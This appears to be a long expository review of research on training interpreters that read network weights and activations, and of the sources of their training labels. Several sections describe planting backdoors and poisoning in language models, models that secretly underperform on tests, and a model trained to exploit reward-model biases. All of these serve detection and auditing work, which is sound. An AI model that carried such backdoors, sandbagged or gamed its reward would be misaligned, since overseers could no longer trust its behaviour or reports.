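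| A falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that shoots at it | a moving target on the bottom row, moving hazards on the way, and that "up" has no effect | that the spaceship fires the hazards |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | the middle row, with targets above and below | that missed shots wrap around the screen; in two of three runs, that the agent shoots at all |

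Astra recovered the layout each time but mostly missed the mechanics. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for less time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was reading the network rather than recalling the game. Astra went beyond the layout in one run on the shooter game. It reasoned that an agent that never leaves its row but has strong weights for "up" and "down" must use those actions for something else, and suggested shooting, with 64% confidence.

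These conditions were also favourable because the inputs were labelled with what each number stood for, whereas activations deep inside a language model have no such labels. Takehi and colleagues came closer to that case when they removed the input and output layers from three small language models and asked which language each had learned. According to Maier, Astra was right in all six attempts, but its confidence was only 48% to 62% with three options to choose from.

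Smaller models can also do some of this. Willison (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, on his laptop and got it to interpret one of the game networks. When the Turing researchers repeated the test, the model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled. It clearly gets some information from the weights, but researchers could not use its answers as labels without checking them.

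Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, suggests in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra has these abilities only because its training included similar earlier experiments led by humans. The Turing researchers also suspect that the models were trained on many interpretability papers or on similar tasks, though they have no direct evidence. If so, reading weights without special training still depends on human-made explanations, and may work worst on mechanisms that nobody has explained yet.

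### Finding a poisoned language model

An auditor would want to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour and what it is. The Turing researchers trained pairs of small language models with 190 million weights, teaching one model in each pair to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned, gave it the weights as text, and did not let it run any code. In a harder version, they used adapters (small sets of changes to a model's weights) that gave a model either a harmless personality or a malicious one, such as that of a habitual liar or a scammer.

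| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 |

Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result could easily be luck. It would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those 32 cases reused the same four adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 32 independent cases would be.

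Astra never described the hidden behaviour or found the keyword, even when it picked the right model. In the 10 successful cases, it detected that certain rare tokens had been trained in one model but not the other, and identified them as the trigger. These tokens were more likely left over from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly reported, wrongly, that it had learned to stop writing too early. Using these answers as behaviour labels would teach an interpreter false explanations, even for models that Astra had correctly identified as poisoned.

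In the most realistic test, one adapter was harmless and the other had a backdoor, so that a keyword made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help. Astra picked the right one in 13 of 32 attempts, and in 17 of 32 when it could reason for longer, which is no better than guessing. None of its 64 answers identified the keyword or the behaviour it triggered.

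## Can networks with planted behaviours supply labels?

The Turing researchers knew which models were poisoned because they had poisoned them, and the same idea can supply labels for training an interpreter. Researchers train many networks, each with a known difference in its training, and use that difference as the behaviour label. This is much easier than planting a program because they don't have to control how the network produces the behaviour. Interpreters trained this way do very well on new examples of the kinds of behaviour they were trained on, but usually much worse on other kinds. Some of their success may come from traces that the planting leaves behind.

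### Backdoors in image classifiers

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, someone adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a label they choose. The network learns to classify ordinary images correctly and to output the chosen label whenever the trigger appears.

Langosco et al. trained an interpreter on the weights of about 4,000 small image classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. It detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. They report "some success" with unfamiliar kinds of trigger. These matter more to an auditor, because an attacker can choose a pattern that no training set contains. Each label is a single yes or no, which is probably one reason 4,000 networks were enough, whereas training a decompiler takes hundreds of thousands.

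Atkinson tested how a small distribution shift affects an interpreter, using his 60,000 classifiers that each pick out one object class from a thousand. On new classifiers of this kind, the interpreter's first guess at the class was right 71.3% of the time. He then trained a few classifiers to recognise two classes instead of one. The interpreter's top two guesses included at least one of the two classes in 28.8% of cases, and both in only 1.4%. Random guesses would include one of them 0.4% of the time, so the interpreter still got some information from the weights, but it lost most of its accuracy after a change that looks trivial to a person.

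Atkinson also tested whether the interpreter responded to what a network computes or only to the general appearance of its weights. He shuffled the units in one layer but left their other connections in place, which breaks the network but keeps the same weight values. An interpreter that depended only on the network's behaviour should then do no better than chance. Atkinson's still named the original class far more often than chance, though it got worse as he shuffled more layers, so it was relying partly on patterns that remain when the network no longer works.

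### Making scarce labels go further

The planted difference can also be an omission. In her Cambridge master's thesis, *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, Dordevic (2023) trained small image classifiers on data with a class left out and had an interpreter predict the missing class from the weights. She gave the networks different random starting weights. Some earlier collections had started every network from the same weights, which she notes makes some properties easier to predict than they would be in practice, even for a simple linear classifier.

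Dordevic wanted to know whether an interpreter could learn something useful about weights before it saw any labels. In her method, masked weight modelling, she cut each network's weights into chunks, hid some of the chunks, and trained the interpreter to fill them in from the rest. The hidden weights are the right answers, so any trained network can serve as a training example. Some language models learn from text the same way, by filling in missing words.

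At first, the interpreter filled every gap with something close to the average weight, but its predictions later became more useful. When Dordevic put the predicted chunks back into the networks, the networks performed noticeably worse than the originals, but better than they did with zeros, averages or random predictions in the gaps.

Dordevic then trained the interpreter on labelled networks. The pre-training improved its predictions of almost all the training settings and performance measures she tried. It also helped with one version of the missing-class task, but it hurt on an easier version in which the answer depends heavily on the last layer. Presumably, a network that never sees a class learns to suppress the output for it, and an interpreter can detect this from the last layer alone. The benefit was largest when there were few labelled networks or when the interpreter tended to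 overfit. Masked weight modelling can therefore help when labels are scarce. Dordevic could not test whether it helps with real explanations, because labels for that task were unavailable, which is why she chose these easier tasks.

### Language models that describe their own fine-tuning

Training thousands of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, but researchers can fine-tune one model thousands of times. They usually do this with a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

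W′ = W + BA.

In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used adapters to mass-produce labelled models:

1. Choose a question, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and a label, such as "Harry Potter".
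2. Instruct a language model to act as a Harry Potter fan and record its responses to many prompts.
3. Fine-tune the base model on these responses, which produces an adapter with a known label.
4. Repeat this with thousands of other labels.
5. Train one more adapter, the interpreter, on all the fine-tuned models together. When it is added to any of them, the combined model should answer the question with the right label.

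This interpreter works inside the subject model instead of reading the weights as a list of numbers. The subject model then generates a description of how fine-tuning changed it.

In the first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic, but only after a secret trigger. One model, for instance, made references to American basketball if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". They trained the interpreter on all but 100 of the adapters and tested it on those. In the second experiment, they trained each of 8,860 adapters on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline, and the interpreter had to recover the headline. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the average grades with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the base:

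| Interpreter trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No interpreter, only the question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each interpreter did very well on its own task but was useless on the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to training data that was too small and lacked variety. On the topic task, the interpreter still worked after quite large changes. It scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data. It also worked on adapters of higher rank and, to some extent, on models with all their weights fine-tuned.

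Goel and colleagues then trained an interpreter on the same models to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 codes right with each of the five base models they tried. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible codes would average only 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts, so the interpreter may have learned nothing. A lack of labels can't be the whole explanation, because all 4,660 training models came with their codes. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to find because a model can reveal its topic just by starting to behave as it was trained to, but has to run its trigger detector backwards to reveal the trigger. They describe this as partly speculation.

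Other researchers do treat the adapter's weights as a list of numbers, but many pairs of matrices give the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all such pairs, so an interpreter doesn't need extra examples to learn to ignore the differences between them. The paper reports strong results at predicting an adapter's attributes and how well it performs.

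### A wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method of Goel and colleagues to a model with 70 billion weights and to many more kinds of behaviour. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roles and harmless quirks such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. They also added a second training stage that teaches the interpreter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. Known labels make this possible because a grader can compare each report with the truth instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

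The interpreter also worked on models unlike those in its training set. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an automated investigator with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the interpreter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The interpreter had never seen a cipher in training, but it also helped identify the behaviour of nine models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, succeeding in 57.8% of attempts with five guesses per model.

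Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important reason for the improvement. They tested the effect of training data mostly on smaller models. With a 14-billion-weight model, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the share of correct reports on new behaviours from the same pool of categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On the benchmark of hidden behaviours, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of models in each category mattered much less. With the 70-billion-weight model, dropping 60% of the behaviours did not lower the benchmark score. So a few hundred labelled models may be enough for this kind of interpreter, and the difficulty is in making them varied.

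The interpreter also has a high rate of false alarms, and often reports behaviours from its training set that the subject model does not have. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that secretly underperform on tests and that human teams had failed to catch in an auditing contest. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about these models and 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that don't underperform. Most of the correct alarms got the details wrong, describing a model that answers badly unless the user gives a password, as in the training examples. Adding a category of harmless expert roles to the training models reduced correct reports on one group of misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the interpreter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

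The interpreter is also much better at detecting changes to a model than at describing behaviours the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues planted two hidden behaviours in models after training the interpreter, and it reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the base model throughout the interpreter's training, the figures fell to 8% and 10%.

Planted labels can be wrong as well, because they record what researchers tried to teach the network, which may not be what it learned. Shenoy and colleagues trained models to show a rare quirk, but some never showed it in tests. Leaving these models out made no clear difference to the interpreter, so a few such errors seem tolerable.

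### Traces of the planting

A more serious objection is that planting a behaviour may make it unnaturally easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, such as documents teaching false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

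δ = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model).

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. To test whether δ still carried information about it, Minder and colleagues converted δ into the words it most resembles, and also added it to the model's activations while the model was generating text. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one of the models a preference for cats. With δ added, this model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "a cozy cat coffee".

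They then gave these results to an automated investigator, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models with no more than five prompts. Without the results, an investigator did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Neither investigator had trained on labelled models.

If the subject of the fine-tuning is this easy to read, an interpreter trained on such models could get a low loss by learning to read the trace. It might then fail on models whose behaviour came from broader training. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and weaker traces after fine-tuning for a specialised field. Goel and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern, since their interpreter could name the topic whatever the trigger was, but never the trigger. These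 results don't prove that interpreters learn to read the trace, and Minder and colleagues did not train an interpreter to test this.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the trace from the fine-tuned model's activation h by restoring the original model's value h₀ along the direction of δ:

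h_new = h − [(h − h₀) · u] u,

where u is δ scaled to length 1. If h₀ = (1, 2), h = (4, 3) and u = (1, 0), for instance, then h_new = (1, 3). The first number returns to its original value and the second keeps its fine-tuned one. In all three models they tested, this made predictions of the fine-tuning texts worse. In two of them it made predictions of ordinary text better, as one would expect if the trace is overfitting. The third had changed so much in fine-tuning that restoring almost any direction disrupted it.

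As a remedy, they propose mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They kept 40,000 texts that teach a false fact and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding just 4,000 weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the investigators could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, so too much ordinary text could make a correct label wrong. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces with the first 4,000 added texts. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant words remained even with 80,000.

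Shenoy and colleagues took such precautions. In their models with rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the training responses show the quirk, a stronger dilution than any Minder and colleagues tried. They also removed explicit mentions of the planted rule from some of the data and added examples in which a false trigger has no effect. These measures make the interpreter less likely to rely on traces, but they can't rule out traces nobody has thought to look for. Minder and colleagues tested the remedy only on false facts in three small models, and they say it remains unclear how the traces arise and what other traces narrow fine-tuning leaves. A useful next experiment would be to train one interpreter on narrowly fine-tuned models and another on models trained on diluted data, then compare the two interpreters on models that acquired their behaviour in ordinary training.

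### Measuring behaviours instead of planting them

Researchers can avoid planting behaviours by taking models that other people have fine-tuned for their own purposes and measuring what changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, did this with 213 adapters from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They argue that planted behaviours poorly represent what happens in practice, because fine-tuning often makes a model less safe without anyone intending it.

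They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had a language model rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The label for a category is based on the shift

Δ = (average rating of the fine-tuned model) − (average rating of the original).

A positive shift means that the model became riskier. The interpreter had to report whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same. Yoshida and colleagues compared an interpreter like that of Goel and colleagues with a new design, which processes the fine-tuned adapter's contribution at each layer separately from that of the original weights. This is how often each gave the right answer:

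| Tested on | Base model | Always the most common training label | Standard interpreter | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B | 53.7% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
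| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the method generalises to new models and categories, but the evidence is fairly weak. Both interpreters clearly beat the constant answer only on familiar models, where they may succeed partly by recognising a model that became riskier in other categories. With new models and new categories, the standard interpreter did worse than the constant answer, and the new design barely beat it on Gemma. On a score that gives all three answers equal weight, the new design did worse there than random guessing (26.3 against 31.3). Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so small differences mean little.

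These results are much weaker than those on planted behaviours. That could be because planting makes behaviours easier to read, but the task is also different and there were far fewer models to learn from. Measured labels also miss behaviours with hidden triggers, as ordinary testing does, so researchers still have to plant those.

### Why these labels do not teach mechanism

Two models with the same planted behaviour can compute it in different ways, as the two XOR networks do. They still get the same label, so an interpreter that can tell them apart has the same loss as one that can't. The researchers could not add the missing information to the label, because they chose only the training data and don't know which solution each model learned.

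An interpreter may not need to learn anything about mechanism to do well on labels from planted behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full-sized one. They take this as a sign that the training mostly draws out information the subject model could already almost put into words. A model may well have such information about a planted habit, like mentioning tidal pools, but it may have none about the attention heads responsible.

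Even the reasons behind a behaviour can be missing from the reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested an interpreter on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. The interpreter reported 16 of the model's 52 known habits, but never that they all served to raise its score. For the models that respond to ciphers, it reported the harmful compliance but not the cipher. Researchers could plant a mechanism along with a behaviour by adding swap tests to the fine-tuning, as Gupta and colleagues did for *InterpBench*, but they would first have to write down the steps for every behaviour.

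## Can probes and other existing tools supply the labels?

Researchers have to alter the subject model to plant a behaviour in it. They could instead leave the model unchanged, run an existing interpretability tool on it and use the tool's output as the label. Tools can label thousands of ordinary trained models, and some reveal something about what happens inside them. But the interpreter also learns the tool's mistakes, and collecting more labels does not correct mistakes that the tool makes consistently.

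### Turning a tool into a teacher

Researchers call this kind of training distillation: a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Here the tool is the teacher and the interpreter is the student. With probes as teachers, the procedure would be:

1. Train a probe for each of, say, a hundred properties, such as whether the text is in French.
2. Run the subject model on many texts and record its activations.
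3. Apply the probes to the activations and write each result as a question with its answer, such as "Is the text in French?" and "yes".
4. Fine-tune a language model to give these answers when it receives the activations and the question.
5. Test it on new activations, and on properties for which nobody trained a probe.

The main gain would come in step 5. A hundred probes cover only a hundred questions, but the interpreter takes questions as text, so a user could ask about Portuguese even if no probe covered it. The interpreter could also answer in whole sentences.

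The same procedure works with other tools. Let T(M, q) be a tool's answer to question q about the subject model M, and let p be the probability that the interpreter assigns to this answer. Training minimizes the average of −log p. An answer with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on the true answer, so training penalizes the interpreter for giving the correct answer when the tool is wrong.

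### Models that explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three tools other than probes to supply training labels. For sparse autoencoder features, they took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public website. Software collects the passages in which a feature is most active, and a language model writes the label by summarising what the passages have in common. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the subject model's activations. Li and colleagues inserted this direction into a question in place of a word and trained the interpreter to answer with the label.

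They also used activation patching, which replaces an internal value to measure the effect. For example, the subject model reads "Paris is the capital of" and answers "France". They copy the model's activations at one position from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and insert them into the Paris run. The label records whether the answer changes, and to what. For the remaining tool, they add a hint such as "The answer is B" after a multiple-choice question, and the label records how the answer changes when they remove it. They had about 12,600 hint-removal training examples for each subject model and more than 13,000 patching examples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

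The next table shows how well various interpreters described the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely the description matches the label, for 1,550 features that were not in the training data. For the other scores, a second model uses the description to predict how active the direction will be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, times 100. The interpreters had trained only on single features, so the scores on full activations test them on a new kind of input.

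| Source of the description | Match with label | Predicting activity: features | Predicting activity: full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, with activations translated | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
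| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| The labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Training clearly taught Llama to do more than look up the nearest known feature. On full activations, though, the trained model scored only 6 points higher than the best untrained attempt.

Labels also go further when the interpreter starts as a copy of the subject model. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of those available, Llama reached 71% of its final match with the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score. On the intervention tasks, each model again predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. These are the shares of answers that were exactly right:

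| Subject model | Intervention | Interpreter is the same model | Interpreter is the other model | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways that other models can't. Their results suggest that the advantage comes from similar activations. Llama-3-8B, whose activations are almost the same as its successor's, explained the successor's features as well as the successor did. Translating the activations before training raised the score of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Google's Gemma-2-9B was an exception, because a version of the model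 trained to follow instructions described its features best (57.1, against 43.5 for the model itself). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model computes with its own kind of activations and another model first has to learn to read them. An even simpler explanation for the hints is that the interpreter sees the question, and a copy of the subject model can work out what it would answer without the hint.

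Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the feature task in *SAEVerbalizer*, using stricter labels. They had a language model check whether the passages behind each Neuronpedia label shared a clear pattern and whether the description was specific and fitted them, and discarded labels that scored badly. They then trained Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, to describe features from one of its own layers. Its descriptions matched the labels for 1.6% of new features before training, 36.4% after 1,500 labels and 52.3% after 48,000, so most of the improvement came from the first 1,500. The interpreter also handled features from a second sparse autoencoder on the same layer without further training.

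After a linear map had translated the features of a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, the large interpreter described them slightly better than that model's own interpreter did (18.2% against 17.6%). It did worse with a 4-billion-weight model (32.8% against 37.6%). Size may therefore sometimes make up for an interpreter not being a copy of the model it describes, but Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a difference of less than one point means little. They also tried layers separately, with 12,000 labels each. Agreement was 48.1% at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53, so success in one part of a model does not guarantee success elsewhere. Training activation oracles on labels of this kind has had mixed results.

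### What a probe's answer means

A probe can be accurate and still make a poor teacher, because some of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself has memorised. A probe for parts of speech, for example, might simply learn that "walk" is usually a verb, whether or not the subject model treats it as one in a given sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe on these invented tags. They then calculate

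selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 94.3% of real tags right but also 74.5% of random ones, a selectivity of only 19.8 points. The paper disputes that this makes it a bad probe, because its success on the random tags may come partly from information in the activations, presumably the identity of each word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe is bad. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is a reason to prefer simple probes as sources of labels.

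Even when information is definitely in the activations, the subject model may not use it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the rest of the network uses only a. A probe can read b perfectly, but setting b to 0 doesn't change the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested for this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measuring whether its word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property for its predictions.

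The wording of the label therefore matters. If a probe detects an applicant's sex in the activations of a model that assesses loan applications, "the activations contain the applicant's sex" is a correct label, but "the model uses the applicant's sex" may be false. An interpreter trained on labels like the second would learn to explain the model's decisions by information the model didn't use.

### When most positive labels are wrong

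For rare properties, even a fairly accurate probe produces mostly false positive labels. Suppose 5% of texts are in French, and a probe detects 90% of them but also wrongly reports French in 10% of the others. For 1,000 texts, this gives:

| | Probe answers yes | Probe answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not French | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 positive labels are right, or 32%. In general, if a share r of cases have the property, s is the share of those that the probe detects, and f is its false positive rate, then

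share of positive labels that are right = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r)).

The same probe's "yes" answers are right 90% of the time if half the texts are French, but only 8% of the time if one in a hundred is. A researcher who tests the probe on a collection that is half French would miss the problem. Overall accuracy is misleading too, since the probe gets 90% of the 1,000 texts right, while answering "no" every time would get 95% right.

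Detecting more of the French texts would hardly help. If a probe found all 50 but made as many false positives, only 34% of its positive labels would be right. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% instead would raise the figure to 83%. One way to reduce false positives is to accept a positive label only when two probes agree. If their mistakes were independent, both would label about 40 French texts and 10 others as French, and 81% of the accepted labels would be right. But two probes trained on the same activations and examples probably make many of the same mistakes.

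### Can the interpreter outperform its teacher?

The interpreter can be more accurate than these labels if the probe's mistakes are random, meaning that the probe is equally likely to be wrong about any text. The loss is then lowest when the interpreter gives "yes" a probability of 90% for French texts and 10% for all others. If it always outputs the more likely answer, it is right about all 1,000 texts, even though two thirds of the positive labels were wrong. To achieve this, the interpreter needs enough examples and must not memorise individual labels.

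Suppose instead that the 95 false positives are exactly the English texts about France. Every such text has a positive label, so the interpreter learns to call them French, and more labels from the same probe only reinforce the mistake. Real probes are probably closer to this case, because a trained probe applies one fixed rule to every activation, so its mistakes can act like random noise only if the interpreter does not learn that rule.

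Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation give some hope. In 2023, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model at the level of GPT-4 using only labels from a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. The student did better than its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out a bound that earlier theorists derived for such cases:

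student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how much the student disagrees with its teacher, and ε is a remainder. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The bound also depends on assumptions, for example that the student can represent the truth.

A more recent theory paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), shows that a simple linear student inherits the part of its teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, suppose the teacher's squared error of 5 consists of two independent parts, 4 and 1, and the student has an unavoidable error of 2. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6. The paper describes a pair of cases with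 these same totals, so a teacher's accuracy alone does not determine how good its student will be.

This is discouraging for interpreters made from language models, because a language model can easily represent a rule like "mentions France", so it would probably learn the probe's mistake. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the student had probably learned much of what it needed before it was trained on the weak labels. An interpreter has also learned what French is, but it may have learned little about another model's activations. This could be another reason to start from a copy of the subject model.

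*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied consistent bias. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always does better than its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. Probes may often face such a mismatch, because researchers can train them on small, carefully balanced collections and then apply them to ordinary text. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

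Unlabelled data alone cannot show which teacher to trust. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same two teachers and the same unlabelled data, but the best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other. A few correct labels can be enough to show which teacher to trust. The number needed grows with the number of teachers, not with the size of the student, at least for linear students. Even a small number of planted programs or behaviours might therefore be useful for choosing among tools that label everything else.

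### Interpreters that improve on Neuronpedia

There is some direct evidence that interpreters can outperform their labels. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the trained Llama's descriptions predicted feature activity slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels did (45.1 against 43.3). Li and colleagues also examined 100 answers that the grader had scored zero, and blamed the label in 43.5% of cases and the interpreter's own unexplained errors in about 27%. For instance, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentions technical terms from computing, while the interpreter wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". Because a wrong label can make a good description score zero, wrong labels are overrepresented among these 100 answers, which therefore don't show how many labels are wrong overall.

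He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an interpreter to do more than imitate existing labels. They first trained it on Neuronpedia labels and had it write several descriptions of each new feature. Another language model wrote short texts to fit each description, and the researchers ran these through the subject model to measure how strongly they activated the feature. They then trained the interpreter to prefer descriptions whose texts activated the feature, and repeated the process once.

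The version trained only on labels did worst. The first round of feedback raised the share of texts that triggered the feature by 26 percentage points in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the finished interpreter reached 46.1%, compared with 21.0% for the labels it started from and 40.0% for better labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had labelled one feature as being about verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that label did not activate it. The interpreter described the feature as responding to film titles with the word "Hates", and a text written from that description did activate it.

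Part of this advantage comes from testing the interpreter on a task very close to the one it was trained on. The feedback also depends only on the strongest response among a description's texts, so a description that covers one strong trigger and omits others could still get full marks. However, the finished interpreter also scored higher than its starting labels (71.0 against 62.7 on the same Gemma layer) on how well descriptions match the feature's effect on the model's output, a measure that was not part of the feedback. Feedback from the subject model can therefore correct some of the errors in borrowed labels.

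### Labels from interventions

A feature label summarises which inputs a feature is active on, but not what its activity does. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht agree with the criticism that predicting activations is not enough to validate an explanation, and that researchers also need to intervene. A patching label records what happened when someone changed the model. This prevents researchers from mistaking unused information for a cause, as they can with a probe.

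It can even distinguish networks whose behaviour is identical. For example, we can run each of the two XOR networks from the beginning on the input (0, 1) and replace the first hidden unit's value with its value for (1, 0). In the sum network, this unit is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In the difference network, the unit changes from 0 to 1 and the output rises to 2. An interpreter has to distinguish the two mechanisms to predict such results correctly, but it doesn't have to state the steps. Each label also covers only one replacement on one input.

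But an interpreter can often predict the result of an intervention without reading the activations, because the text and the position of the intervention already reveal a lot. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen interpreter without the inserted activation, its share of exactly right answers fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. In the training data for Llama, replacing the activation at the end of the sentence's subject (such as "Paris") in the first eight layers changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 examples. The researchers had balanced the data to limit such regularities. Otherwise, the interpreter could have done well by almost always predicting no change.

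*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies Hewitt and Liang's idea to this problem. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes did better than the control probes in all 50 cases, so they were using more than position. An interpreter trained on patching results should be tested the same way.

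Researchers can also design the task so that only the activations contain the answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an adapter trained to report which state the researchers had injected into a language model. They used the same text for every state, so the adapter could not get the answer from the words. These labels are certain, but they describe injected states, and an interpreter that recognises those may not recognise states that arise on their own.

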